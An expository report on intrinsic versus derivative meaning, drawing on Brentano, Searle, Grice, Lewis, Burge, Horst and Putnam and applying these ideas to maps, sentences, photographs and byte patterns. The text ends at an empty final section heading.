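# Intrinsic and derivative meaning in images, words and computer programs

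## Two ways of being about something

Intentionality is the philosophical term for aboutness, the property of standing for something else or pointing to it. Thoughts, words, pictures and maps have it, but most things do not. A belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything, as Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality*.

On a widely held view, thoughts and books are about things in different ways. The ink in a book about Paris stands for Paris because a writer meant it to and because people who know the language read it that way. A thought about Paris seems to be about Paris without anyone having to interpret it. Philosophers call the thought's meaning intrinsic, original or underived, and the ink's meaning derivative or derived. The distinction belongs to the philosophy of mind and of language, and it comes up whenever people ask whether a photograph,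 a computer program or the internal state of a machine means anything apart from its makers and users. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, deny that the distinction marks a real difference.

The word "intentionality" can mislead. It comes from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at, and has no special link with intending to act. An intention to finish an article by Friday is about something, but so is a fear of snakes. The word is also easily confused with "intensionality", spelled with an s, which is a logical feature of sentences. A place in a sentence is intensional if replacing the expression there with another for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did, although "Cicero" and "Tully" name one man. Dennett and Haugeland treat intensionality as a test for talk about aboutness. Speaks (2007),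 in *Intentionality*, doubts that it can serve as one. Someone who says that a blue line on a map represents the St. Joseph River is describing a case of aboutness, yet the statement seems to stay true whichever name for the river is used.

### Content, vehicle and error

Speaks's examples include his belief that the weather in South Bend, Indiana, is dreary, the blue stripe on his map of the city, and the needle of his car's fuel gauge. In each case a physical thing carries the meaning. Philosophers call that thing the vehicle, and what it presents as being so its content. On the map, the vehicle is ink and the content is that the river follows a certain course. On the fuel gauge, the vehicle is the angle of the needle and the content is, say, that the tank is half full. The vehicle of the belief is presumably a brain state. Ordinary speech blurs the difference because "belief" can name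 either a person's state or its content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* notes. Two people who share a belief share its content rather than a brain state.

Vehicle and content can vary independently. A fuel gauge needle at the midpoint of its dial and the sentence "the tank is half full" have almost nothing physical in common, but they represent much the same thing. The same needle at the same angle on an oil-pressure dial represents something else.

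Content also differs from the object, if any, that a representation picks out. A person can want a two-ton diamond although none exists. Belief in Poseidon and belief in Santa Claus are different beliefs, although neither figure exists. Two expressions can also pick out the same things and still differ in content. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of the same animals, but someone who calls Dolly the sheep a creature with a heart has said nothing about her kidneys. According to Speaks, the usual view is that content determines what a representation refers to. "Zeus" still counts as a case of aboutness because it has content, even though that content determines no referent.

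Because a representation has a content, it can misrepresent, which means that its content is false or inaccurate. A map can show the river on the wrong side of the town, and a fuel gauge can stick at half when the tank is dry. Desires are neither true nor false, but they can be satisfied or unsatisfied. In *Intentionality and Perception*, a study of the American philosopher John Searle, Jafarov (2019) explains Searle's term "conditions of satisfaction", which applies to both beliefs and desires. These are the conditions that must hold for the state to be satisfied. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and a desire is satisfied if things turn out as the person wants.

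In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle calls the possibility of a mistake a good clue that something has aboutness. His example is a phantom limb, where a person feels pain in a part of the body that is no longer there. Error also helps show where a state's content comes from. Dennett and Haugeland describe a drinks machine that enters a certain state whenever it accepts a US quarter. A metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into the same state. The laws of physics cover both events equally well, and nothing in the mechanism marks the slug as a mistake. It counts as one because the people who design, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters, not quarters-or-slugs. Any theory on which a state has meaning of its own must find a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on what such people want.

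### Brentano's thesis and the trouble with maps

Modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano, a German philosopher and psychologist who revived the medieval term in 1874. Brentano held that every mental phenomenon is directed towards an object. In love something is loved, and in judgement something is affirmed or denied. He added that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws three theses from the passage. The first is that mental states point at things other than themselves. The second is that these objects have a peculiar status, which Brentano called "intentional inexistence". Interpreters still argue over whether this means existing in the mind or not needing to exist at all. The third is that aboutness is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental states, and only mental states, have it. The third thesis is the one that matters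 here, and this report calls it "Brentano's thesis".

It requires that every mental state be about something, and that everything that is about something be a mental state. Pains and itches are possible counterexamples to the first requirement. Searle thinks that a pain represents nothing beyond itself, though he allows that its felt location refers to a part of the body. Others think the whole sensation is about the place that hurts.

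The other demand, that only mental states have aboutness, seems to face a worse problem. A map is about a city, a sentence is about Napoleon and a fuel gauge is about a tank, but none of them is a state of mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives pictures and signposts as further examples. Brentano's thesis, as he stated it, therefore seems plainly false.

The standard defence is that paper and needles get their aboutness from something else. A painting has a subject because a painter gave it one, and a sound is a word because a speaker or a community uses it as one. Speaks therefore restates the thesis as the claim that only mental phenomena have *original* aboutness. The map is not a counterexample to this version, since its meaning comes from the minds of mapmakers and the people who use their maps.

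Anyone who adopts this defence must explain the meaning of words, maps and gauges in terms of thoughts. The best-known attempt, Paul Grice's, explains the meaning of words by what speakers intend to convey with them. Speaks reports widespread, though far from universal, agreement that some such explanation of language will succeed. The defence also does not explain where the original aboutness comes from. Brentano is associated with the further view that nothing non-mental could explain it. Most recent theorists reject that view and have looked for the source of content in, for instance, the causes of internal states.

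One can accept the distinction without accepting Brentano's thesis in either form. Even if maps borrow their meaning, it does not follow that only a mind could have meaning without borrowing it.

### Intrinsic, derivative and as-if meaning

A state of a system has *intrinsic* meaning if it has content that does not come from anyone's reading of it. Something has *derivative* meaning if it has content only because another meaningful thing, such as an author's intention or a convention among readers, gives it that content.

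Speaks defines original aboutness slightly differently, as aboutness that one cannot explain in terms of other things that have aboutness. Taken literally, this is stricter than the definition in terms of borrowing. A woman's belief that the bank has closed may owe part of its content to her other beliefs about banks, in which case it is not original by Speaks's definition. It is still original by the borrowing definition, because every state that helps to explain its content is her own. Both definitions give the same result for the map and the sentence.

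Searle adds a contrast with cases that involve no meaning at all, using three remarks about thirst. The first is "I am thirsty," said truly. The speaker has a state that is about something, since thirst involves a desire to drink, and that state doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. The second is that the French sentence *j'ai grand soif* means "I am very thirsty." This is also literally true, but the same string of letters could have meant something else or nothing. Its meaning derives from the states that French speakers use it to express. The third is that the lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week. The lawn is in a condition in which a person would be thirsty, but it has no state that is about anything, and the remark is a harmless figure of speech.

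Searle calls the lawn's aboutness "as-if" and insists that it is not a kind of aboutness at all. The same goes for a thermostat that "perceives" a change in temperature. The French sentence differs from both because it really does mean something. People sometimes treat both derivative and as-if meaning as "not really meaning anything", which loses Searle's distinction between them. Unlike the lawn, a map of California can be right or wrong about its subject.

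Searle uses a *reductio* to argue that as-if meaning must be kept separate from real meaning. Everything in nature behaves with some regularity, so anything can be described as if it had aims. A falling stone "wants" to reach the centre of the earth and "follows" a rule about how fast to get there. If such descriptions were as literal as saying that a person is thirsty, everything in the universe would have a mind. Searle admits that fleas and grasshoppers are hard to place, but replies that marginal cases do not abolish a distinction. The argument has some force, but only against someone who refuses to separate real from figurative aboutness. It gives no reason to divide real aboutness into borrowed and unborrowed forms, so a philosopher could agree that the stone has only as-if meaning and still reject Searle's view that a sentence's meaning is borrowed.

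### Taking the reader away

We can test whether something's meaning is intrinsic or derivative with a thought experiment. We imagine changing or removing all its outside readers while the thing itself, its own history, its surroundings and its behaviour stay the same. The meaning is derivative if the content would change, and intrinsic if it would not.

"Reader" means anyone whose thoughts or conventions might give the thing a meaning, including authors, designers and owners. For a manufactured object, only the physical history stays fixed, so the pen strokes or assembly steps are the same but the maker's purposes can vary. A reader is "outside" if they are not part of the system in question, so a diary's owner is an outside reader of the diary. Other people may also be part of the surroundings, and in that role they stay fixed. For example, a man's thought about his mother may well depend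 on her existence, but she does not give the thought its content by interpreting it.

The French sentence fails the test. If French speakers began using *soif* for hunger, the same ink marks would be about hunger, and if there had never been any French speakers, the marks would mean nothing. The drinks machine also fails. If its owners decide tomorrow that it should accept brass tokens of the same size and weight as a quarter, then accepting a quarter becomes a mistake, although the mechanism has not changed. A person's thirst seems to pass. If everyone else vanished, or agreed to describe her as sleepy, she would still want a drink.

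The fuel gauge is a less simple case. If every driver and engineer were gone, the float would still sink as the tank emptied and the needle would still fall with it, so the needle would remain reliably connected to the fuel. But there no longer seems to be a standard by which a stuck needle is *wrong* rather than just stuck. The central problem for causal theories of content is whether a reliable connection can supply such a standard by itself.

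The test applies only to things that have content in the first place. A lawn would be unchanged if there were no gardeners, but that does not make its "thirst" intrinsic. One should therefore first ask whether the thing could be mistaken or satisfied. The verdicts also depend on judgements about imagined cases, and someone who thinks that even human beliefs have content only under an interpretation will not accept that the thirsty woman passes.

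### The word "intrinsic"

Philosophers ordinarily call a property intrinsic if a thing has it regardless of its relations to other things. Searle's example is the moon, which has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth. If "intrinsic meaning" followed this usage, it would be meaning determined entirely by a system's internal make-up, and many philosophers think hardly any thoughts have meaning of that sort.

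Their best-known reason is a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. It describes a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers and taps is not H2O but a different compound, XYZ. The inhabitants call this liquid "water" and would describe it just as people on Earth describe water. Putnam concluded that the two groups nevertheless have different thoughts. People on Earth are thinking of H2O and their counterparts of XYZ, because those are the substances each group has encountered. On this account, the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's causal links to the world.

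Such content is relational, but it does not come from an interpreter. A thought about water is about H2O whether or not anyone interprets it that way, just as the moon would orbit the earth even if nobody had ever called it a satellite. The content is therefore intrinsic in the sense used here, which allows it to depend on things outside the thinker but not on anyone's interpretation. So the test holds a thing's surroundings fixed and varies only the readers. Searle rejects Putnam's kind of content, but he says that his distinctions do not depend on the rejection. He stipulates that "intrinsic" means the real thing, as opposed to the merely as-if and the derived.

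Searle has not always kept to the stipulation. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains of an "exasperating proliferation of meanings" and lists three. Sometimes Searle calls a feature intrinsic to physics if lower-level physical properties suffice to determine it, and sometimes if it can be defined in physical terms. Most often he uses "intrinsic" to mean real, in contrast with as-if, derived or observer-relative. A feature can be intrinsic in one of these senses but not in another. Physics may have no definition of "heart", but hearts are real and beat whether or not anyone classifies them. So showing that a feature of a machine is not intrinsic in the second sense does not show that it exists only for an observer.

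"Derived" is itself ambiguous. Human minds derive from natural selection, and one might say that their aboutness derives from it too, in a biological sense. Jafarov separates this from the semantic sense, in which a sentence derives its meaning from people who assign it one. Meaning is borrowed only in the semantic sense. A child owes her brain to her parents, but they do not decide what her thoughts are about. Similarly, the fact that somebody built a machine does not settle whether its states could have a meaning of their own.

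## How words get their meaning from the people who use them

The British philosopher Paul Grice explained in two stages how words get their meaning from speakers' intentions. He first had to pick out the kind of meaning that words have, because people also say that things like spots and clouds "mean" something.

### Natural and non-natural meaning

Spots on a patient can mean measles, and three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings non-natural.

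It makes no sense to say that the spots meant measles but the patient didn't have measles. If the conductor rings three times by mistake, however, the rings still mean that the bus is full, even if half the seats are empty. Unlike with the spots, we can also put the meaning of the rings in quotation marks ("the bus is full") and infer that somebody meant something by them, or should have.

Misrepresentation is impossible with natural meaning, so smoke without a fire is not a false report of a fire. Grice preferred the terms "natural" and "non-natural" meaning to the older contrast between natural and conventional signs, because a gesture can have non-natural meaning without any convention.

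The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson had suggested that causes could explain non-natural meaning too. On his account, roughly, a sign has meaning if it tends to produce an attitude in hearers and tends to result from that attitude in speakers, because of how people have been conditioned. Grice replied that people have learned to conclude that a man putting on a tail coat is going to a dance, but the coat doesn't mean that he is. Stevenson could exclude the coat by requiring that the conditioning come from using the sign in communication, but then his theory would rely on part of what it is supposed to explain.

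### Grice's two stages

The first stage of Grice's theory concerns what a person means on one occasion. Grice develops his definition by revising simpler ones that fail. He argues that to mean something, a person must intend both to produce a belief in an audience and to have the audience recognise that intention. Suppose a man leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, but he doesn't mean by the handkerchief that the owner is guilty, since his plan depends on the detective not noticing his intention.

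Telling someone something takes more than intending them to believe it and to recognize that intention. Herod has both intentions when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, but he shows her that John is dead rather than telling her. To show the difference, Grice compares two ways of informing a husband that another man has been too familiar with his wife. A photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident, but a drawing would do so only if he thought the person who drew it was trying to inform him and not just doodling.

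Grice holds that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce a belief in an audience, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the belief. He applies the same account to orders and requests, where the intended effect is an action. He adds that the recognition must give the audience a reason for the belief or action, not just cause it. If a man blushed whenever he recognised that a certain grunt was meant to make him blush, the grunt would still mean nothing, because the recognition would only cause the blush.

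In the second stage, Grice moves from what a speaker means on one occasion to what an expression means in general. As a "first shot", he suggests that this depends on what people in general intend to bring about by uttering the expression, with the same condition about recognizing the intention. *Soif* means thirst because French speakers regularly use it to get others to believe things about thirst. Grice does not suppose that they plan this consciously. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, we take a speaker to intend what people normally convey with the words.

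One objection is that a speaker's intentions determine less than the first stage claims. Searle (1965), in *What is a speech act?*, imagines an American soldier captured by Italian troops during the Second World War. He wants them to think he is a German officer, but the only German he remembers is a line of poetry about the land where the lemon trees bloom. He recites it, hoping that his captors know no German and will recognise that he means to convince them. Grice's conditions seem to hold, yet the line doesn't mean "I am a German officer." According to the Open University's *Language and thought*, Searle concludes that what an utterance means also depends on the meaning of the expressions used. A follower of Grice can reply by separating the two stages, saying that the soldier meant that he was a German officer even though his sentence was a question about lemon trees. On either view,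 the sounds have no content of their own but get it from the soldier or from the speakers of German.

### Conventions and imposed conditions

Grice's second stage relies on speakers' intentions being regular but does not explain why they are. The American philosopher David Lewis offered an explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* describes. Lewis treats a language as a function that pairs sentences with meanings. There are countless such functions, including one that pairs *il pleut* with rain and another that pairs it with snow. A community uses one of them by adopting it as a convention, an arbitrary but mutually beneficial solution to a coordination problem, like driving on the left.

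The convention is one of truthfulness and trust. *Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks 2008) adapts it into a set of conditions for a single sentence. The conditions for *il pleut* are that French speakers ordinarily utter it only if they believe that it is raining, and that people who hear it ordinarily come to believe that it is raining. Speakers and hearers also believe that both regularities hold, and expecting them to continue gives each person a reason to conform. They prefer general conformity, a different regularity could have served the same purpose, and they all mutually know these facts.

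That last condition is demanding. Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, pointed out that an isolated people might believe that God gave them the only possible language. Their words would surely still have meaning, even though they didn't know that alternatives existed. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Conventions*, makes a similar point about French speakers who think that their language is innate. Other problems concern unusual sentences. English contains sentences too long for anyone to utter, and Lewis replied that we can extrapolate from the part of the language that people use. It also contains "The number of trees in Canada is odd", which hearers would not come to believe, because they can't imagine that the speaker has any evidence.

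Among critics who reject the starting point, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Noam Chomsky, who studies language as something internal to an individual speaker, and Donald Davidson, who denies that communication depends on shared conventional structures. Faculty of Language (2012), a linguistics blog, describes Chomsky's contrast as between a procedure and a set of pairs. Two procedures can generate the same pairs, and Lewis saw no promising way to make objective sense of the idea that a population uses one rather than the other. If Chomsky is right, some of a sentence's meaning may come from the speaker's biology.

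The objections to Lewis mostly concern his claim that words get their meanings from speakers' mutual knowledge about one another. As Speaks observes, this claim goes beyond the platitude that words owe their meanings largely to our use of them. So the objections don't show that ink has meaning of its own.

Searle (2009), in *What is Language?*, uses his idea of conditions of satisfaction to explain more directly how content passes from mind to sound. Suppose a student repeats *il pleut* to practise her accent. Her intention is satisfied as soon as she makes the right sounds. Later she looks out of the window and says the same words in earnest. Now she also intends the sounds to have a condition of satisfaction, namely that it is raining, which is the same condition that would make her belief true. If she has mistaken a garden sprinkler for rain, she still makes the right sounds, but what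 she says is false. For Searle, to mean something is to impose such a condition on the sounds. To communicate it, she must also intend a hearer to recognise what she has done.

### Four senses of "this symbol means X"

People can agree on all the facts about an inscription and still argue about what it means. The American philosopher Steven Horst (1996) illustrates this in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* with a Sherlock Holmes story of his own. A poisoned lawyer writes PAIN and dies. Inspector Lestrade thinks the lawyer was expressing his agony. Holmes remembers that *pain* is French for bread, and discovers that the lawyer's French housekeeper baked his bread and is his sole heir.

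Horst distinguishes four claims that someone might make by saying that the note means bread:

- The note is *interpretable* as meaning bread, because there is a convention among French speakers that lets them use those letters for bread. Under an English convention it is equally interpretable as meaning pain.
- Its author *intended* it to mean bread. An author can even intend something that no convention supports, like a man who says "cat" in the belief that it is the English word for newspapers.
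- Somebody *interpreted* it as meaning bread, as Holmes did. That would be so even if the lawyer had only scribbled random letters.
- It is interpretable *in principle* as meaning bread, because a community could adopt a convention under which it did.

The fourth claim is true of every object and every meaning, since a community could agree to use oranges, or planets, to stand for bread. Horst holds that once we have answered all four questions, there is no further question of what the inscription "just plain" means.

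His distinctions give different results for three kinds of mark that have no current reader.

| Mark | Interpretable under an actual convention | Intended by an author | Interpreted by someone | Interpretable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter that nobody has opened | Yes | Yes | Not by a recipient | Yes |
| A tablet in an undeciphered script | Yes, under its makers' convention | Yes | Probably once, but not now | Yes |
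| PAIN, left in the sand by waves | Yes, as pain or as bread | No | Only if someone finds it | Yes |

The tablet example relies on past conventions counting, which Horst's discussion implies they do. Nobody alive can read the tablet, but scholars who try to decipher it can get it wrong, because a scribe meant something by it and a community used its signs in a certain way. So a derivative meaning can come entirely from people who died long ago.

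The letters in the sand have no author to settle whether they mean pain or bread, so we can say only that English convention allows the first reading and French convention the second. Grice's theory gives much the same answer, since nobody meant anything by the marks, although they have the shape of a meaningful word. Text from a language model raises a related question if the model has no intentions. The fourth claim, that we *could* read anything into a mark, applies equally to all these cases, so it does not show that all readings of a mark are equally good.

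### Speaking without an audience

People also use words without trying to inform anyone. Speaks notes that critics of Grice point to words used in silent thought, and to ordinary conversations in which speakers seem to lack the intentions his theory requires. Someone may work through a chess problem in words or write herself a shopping list. A student who tells an examiner when the Battle of Waterloo took place is not trying to make the examiner believe it, since the examiner already does.

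The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* records that Grice elaborated his theory in papers of 1968, 1969 and 1982. In the 1969 paper he weakened the intended effect, so that the student need only intend the examiner to think that *she* believes the date. To account for silent thought, his defenders can appeal to the second stage of the theory and say that the chess player relies on the meaning words already have from their public use. This is plausible, but it requires them to give up the idea that every meaningful use of a word involves an audience. Searle's account never required an audience, because it separates meaning something from communicating it.

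A deeper worry is that people may need a language before they can have these intentions. If so, explaining language by these intentions would be circular. The fact that people sometimes think in words doesn't show that they need language first, since they could have other thoughts without words. To show that, one would have to argue that the content of a thought depends on public language.

### Burge's arthritis case

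Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, makes such an argument by imagining a man who has many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it in his wrists for years. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the man with the same body, sensations and physical history, up to the moment when he tells the doctor his fear, but in a community that also uses "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. Burge concludes that in this second case the man has no beliefs about arthritis, because his word means something else, and what he fears may be true. The man's thoughts differ between the two cases, although only his social circumstances differ.

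In *Convention and Language*, Jackman (1999) uses the case to argue against Lewis. Lewis's theory requires speakers who can already tell, each on their own, what their words apply to. But the patient's use of "arthritis" fits English less well than it fits a language in which the word means "tharthritis", Jackman's name for the broader class of ailments. Lewis might reply that speakers try to use words correctly and can ask an expert. But this patient would see no need to ask, and in the eighteenth century no expert could have told water from Putnam's XYZ. Lewis might instead say that the patient intends to talk about *arthritis*, as English speakers do. But this reply assumes that the patient speaks English, which the theory was supposed to explain.

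Michael McKinsey denies that Burge's examples show that all ascriptions of belief depend on the believer's social surroundings. Even one such case still makes it harder to draw a sharp line between thoughts and words, because changing other people's conventions seems to change what the patient thinks. But his thought would depend on those conventions only in part. Without other speakers, he could still have had a thought about the kind of ailment he was calling "arthritis", whereas the letters on a page would have meant nothing without anyone to use them. The experts also cannot all get the content of their thoughts by deferring to one another, so some of it must come from elsewhere.

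### Whether thought can come first

The American philosopher Robert Brandom rejects the order of explanation that Grice and Searle share. *Communication, Language and Autonomy* (Giovagnoli, 2009) describes how Brandom adopts Wilfrid Sellars's metaphor of a game of giving and asking for reasons. A claim gets its content from its place in that game, that is, from what it supports and what counts for or against it. On this view, there are no fully formed beliefs from which words could get their meaning.

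The obvious difficulty is that infants and dogs seem to want and expect things before they can give reasons. Giovagnoli, who works in Brandom's tradition, argues that an account of autonomy must also describe the role of prelinguistic practices. A defender could reply that a dog has something simpler than a belief with a definite content. Even if that is right, an inscription still depends on people, but its meaning now comes from a whole community's practice rather than anyone's private thoughts. If nobody outside the community has to interpret that practice, the community as a whole could have meaning that it doesn't borrow.

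Horst questions whether words and thoughts are meaningful in the same sense. He compares "means" to "healthy". A body is healthy in the primary sense, and food is healthy only because it contributes to a body's health. Similarly, calling an inscription meaningful relates it to someone's conventions or intentions, while calling a thought meaningful makes a different kind of claim. If he is right, we cannot explain why thoughts are about things by saying that the brain contains meaningful symbols, because calling symbols meaningful already presupposes thinkers. The argument doesn't count against Grice, who explains the meaning of words in terms of thoughts.

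One reply is that conventions matter only to the *use* of a language. An abstract language is a function from strings to meanings, and it exists whether or not anybody adopts it. But countless such functions assign different meanings to the same string, so their existence shows only that the string can in principle be interpreted, not that it has any particular meaning.

A better reply is to give "refers" a new sense for brain states, for example by saying that a state refers to whatever stands in a certain causal relation to it. Horst allows this, but warns against sliding back to the ordinary sense. If uses of "Great Emancipator" stand in some causal relation to Abraham Lincoln, it doesn't follow from the meaning of the words that the title refers to him. That conclusion needs the further premise that a title refers to whatever is related to it in that way. Like "water is H2O", the premise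 need not be true by definition, so a causal theorist can try to defend it as a discovery.

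## What a camera image means, and to whom

The French word *soif* looks nothing like thirst, and it means thirst only because French speakers use it that way. A photograph's meaning seems to depend less on people, because light from the scene produces the image, which usually looks like what it shows.

In January 1989, US Navy fighters shot down two Libyan MiG-23s over the Mediterranean. Libya said the planes were unarmed. The American ambassador Vernon Walters then showed blurred photographs of what he claimed was one of the MiGs carrying missiles, and the Libyan ambassador to the United Nations called them fakes. Mitchell (1994), in *Intention and Artifice*, writes that viewers could barely make out an aircraft in the photographs.

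If the photographs were genuine, each was a *trace*, because light from a plane had passed through a lens and left a physical effect. Each also had a slight *likeness* to an armed aircraft, which depends on what a viewer can see in the photograph. Walters put them to a *use* when he made them stand for one of the lost planes to support a claim about it.

What a photograph is of often depends on whether we go by trace, likeness or use. When a film studio photographs an actor made up as Churchill, the picture is a trace of the actor, but it looks like Churchill and stands for him on the film's poster. A hospital brochure may use a photograph of one model in uniform to stand for nurses in general. A badly overexposed frame is still a trace of the scene, even if it doesn't look like anything and isn't used for anything.

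### Why likeness doesn't fix meaning

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that resemblance isn't enough to make a picture represent something. Resemblance is symmetric, so a duchess resembles her portrait as much as it resembles her, but she doesn't represent the portrait. *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, a set of university lecture notes on Goodman, adds his observation that paintings resemble other paintings more than they resemble things in the world. Similarly, a photograph of a castle is flat, rectangular and glossy, so it resembles a photograph of a duchess more than it resembles a castle.

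Goodman thought the core of representation is denotation, the relation between a label and what it labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) explains that he saw pictures as labels, much as words are, that work only within a system of symbols with its own rules. The drawing of an eagle beside a dictionary entry refers to every eagle, while a picture of a unicorn refers to nothing.

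The argument from symmetry shows that representing something isn't the same as resembling it, but resemblance may still play a part. A theory could require both resemblance and something that runs in only one direction, such as a painter's intention or a sitter's effect on the film.

There is also evidence that likeness matters more to what a picture means than Goodman allows. In 1962 Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks reported that a nineteen-month-old child who had never seen a picture could readily interpret drawings and photographs of familiar objects. Sonesson (2010), in *Semiosis and the elusive final interpretant of understanding*, considers this incompatible with any theory that a picture has its meaning simply because people designate it as a sign. A single child is weak evidence about people in general, but the case does show that someone can recognise an object in a picture without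 first learning a code. Some old travellers' tales seem to suggest otherwise. In one, a woman turned a photograph of her son over and over without understanding what it was, but she may only have been unfamiliar with photographs as objects.

Sonesson also points out that the child may have taken a picture of a bird for an odd sort of bird. To treat it as a sign, the child would have to grasp that it is both like a bird and different from one. The experiment shows that the child saw a likeness, but not that the child took the picture to stand for anything. The likeness itself depends partly on the viewer. Hochberg noted that people's tendency to take lines on paper for the edges of an object is a fact about them, not about the light that reaches their eyes. A creature with a different visual system might see only lines.

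People who see the same likeness can interpret it differently. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), describes a picture of an old man walking up a steep path, leaning on a stick. The picture might have looked the same if he had been sliding downhill in that position, and perhaps a Martian would describe it that way. In a simpler example from Mitchell, the same Y-shaped mark is the near corner of a solid cube in one drawing and the far corner of a hollow box in another.

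Wittgenstein adds that he doesn't need to explain why we don't describe the picture as the Martian would. Nyíri (2006), in *Wittgenstein's philosophy of pictures*, complains that the American philosopher Jerry Fodor repeated the example without this remark, which made Wittgenstein seem to think that pictures mean nothing until we interpret them in words. On Nyíri's reading, a great many pictures are unambiguous because of their place in our shared way of life. That still supports the point about likeness, because the marks alone don't rule out the Martian's description.

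A photograph of the old man could look the same whether he was climbing or sliding, but its cause determines which of the two it shows. If he was climbing when the photographer took it, it is a photograph of a man climbing, even if every viewer thinks he is sliding.

Putnam, who invented Twin Earth, describes a case with a likeness but no such cause. At the start of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he imagines an ant whose track in the sand happens to form a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to depict anyone. Putnam expects most people to agree, on reflection, that the line doesn't represent Churchill, although a passer-by could use it to represent him. He says the same about a track that happens to spell Churchill's name.

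Unlike the ant, a portrait painter intends to depict Churchill and has a causal connection with him. An unattended camera that photographs Churchill crossing a garden has the causal connection but not the intention. So the ant example shows that likeness is not enough for meaning, but it leaves open whether an image causally connected to its subject could have a meaning of its own.

### Four bytes

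A digital camera stores its trace as numbers, and the same stored pattern can be read as many things besides an image. Computers store data in bytes, groups of eight binary digits, and programmers often write each byte as two hexadecimal (base-16) digits. The byte 43, for instance, is four sixteens plus three, or 67. The table gives six readings of the four bytes 43 41 54 21.

| Rule for reading the bytes | Result |
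|---|---|
| Text, one character per byte | CAT! |
| A whole number, largest part first | 1,128,354,849 |
| A whole number, smallest part first | 559,169,859 |
| A floating-point number, largest part first | 193.33 (rounded) |
| Four grey pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255 | Brightness 67, 65, 84 and 33 |
| One pixel with red, green, blue and opacity | A dark bluish grey, about 13% opaque |

Every row applies a standard rule correctly. The floating-point rule, for example, divides the 32 binary digits into a sign, an exponent and a fraction, giving about 1.5104 × 2⁷. The bytes don't determine which rule to use. Someone who knows that they are four grey pixels must still know whether the pixels form a row or a square, and whether 0 is black or, as in a negative, white.

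An image file usually begins with a header, a few bytes that identify the format and give the picture's dimensions. But the header is also made of bytes, and a program needs a rule for reading those too. *Philosophical Investigations* contains a similar argument about pictures. Wittgenstein considers adding to a drawing of a cube a diagram showing how to project it, with lines joining one cube to another, and says we can imagine different ways of applying the diagram as well.

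Some readings of the four bytes are still better than others, depending on how the bytes were produced. If a camera wrote them, the third is 84 because more light fell on that point of the sensor than on its neighbours, and the word "CAT!" is a coincidence. If someone typed them in a message, "CAT!" is the right reading and the brightness values are a coincidence. So the example shows only that a pattern alone doesn't determine its meaning. The test for intrinsic meaning removes a thing's readers but not its physical history, and that history might still give the camera's bytes a content.

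### Photographs that nobody looks at

Suppose a camera in a forest photographs a passing fox and nobody ever collects the picture. If a badger had passed instead, the picture would have been different, whatever anyone believed. Similarly, a narrow tree ring in a dry region indicates a year of poor rain, and it did so before there were any botanists. The ring is a natural sign, which means that it indicates a fact because it is reliably connected with that fact. These cases are the best reason to think that an image can mean something without a reader.

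The British philosopher Roger Scruton argued that a painting is related to its subject by the artist's intention, but a photograph is related to its subject by a causal process. To illustrate the difference, Mitchell notes that a painter can paint an angel, although none exists, or a horse that is no particular horse, but nobody can photograph either.

The American philosopher Kendall Walton argued in *Transparent Pictures* (1984) that photographs are transparent, meaning that we literally see things through them, as we do through a telescope. In *Looking Again through Photographs* (1986), he wrote that he occasionally sees his great-grandfather, who died before Walton was born.

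Cohen and Meskin's *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* sets out the similarities between photographs and ordinary sight that Walton relies on. A photograph of a frowning ancestor would have looked different if she had been smiling. How her face appears in it does not depend on anyone's beliefs about her face, whereas a painter who wrongly thinks her sitter has grey eyes may well paint them grey. As in ordinary sight, the things viewers confuse in photographs tend to be really alike.

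Cohen and Meskin don't accept that we see through photographs. Ordinary sight, like a mirror, carries information about where an object is in relation to the viewer, so the view changes when that relation does. But someone can move a photograph of her grandmother across a room without changing the image. Cohen and Meskin do agree that photographs carry information about the visible properties of things, which they understand as an objective, probabilistic link that holds whatever anyone believes. Their dispute with Walton about the word "see" therefore doesn't affect the case of the fox.

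According to Cohen and Meskin, how much viewers trust a picture does depend on their beliefs about it. People generally recognise a photograph as a photograph and expect photographs to be informative, whereas they see an accurate portrait as just another painting. Such beliefs can even affect the experience of looking. Hopkins, in *Factive pictorial experience*, mentions that this experience shifts when we find that a supposed photograph is really a hyperrealistic painting.

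Photographers' intentions matter more than Scruton admits. They choose where to stand, what to include and when to press the button, and Mitchell quotes the photographer Lewis Hine's remark that "while photographs may not lie, liars may photograph." Mitchell places images on a scale, from those that an artist makes mark by mark to those that an automatic process makes from data about the object. He warns that a digital picture may fall anywhere on this scale, because people can alter it easily and leave no obvious signs. That is a good reason to be careful with pictures of unknown origin, but it doesn't apply to the picture of the fox, since nobody chose when to take it or altered the file.

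### What a trace lacks

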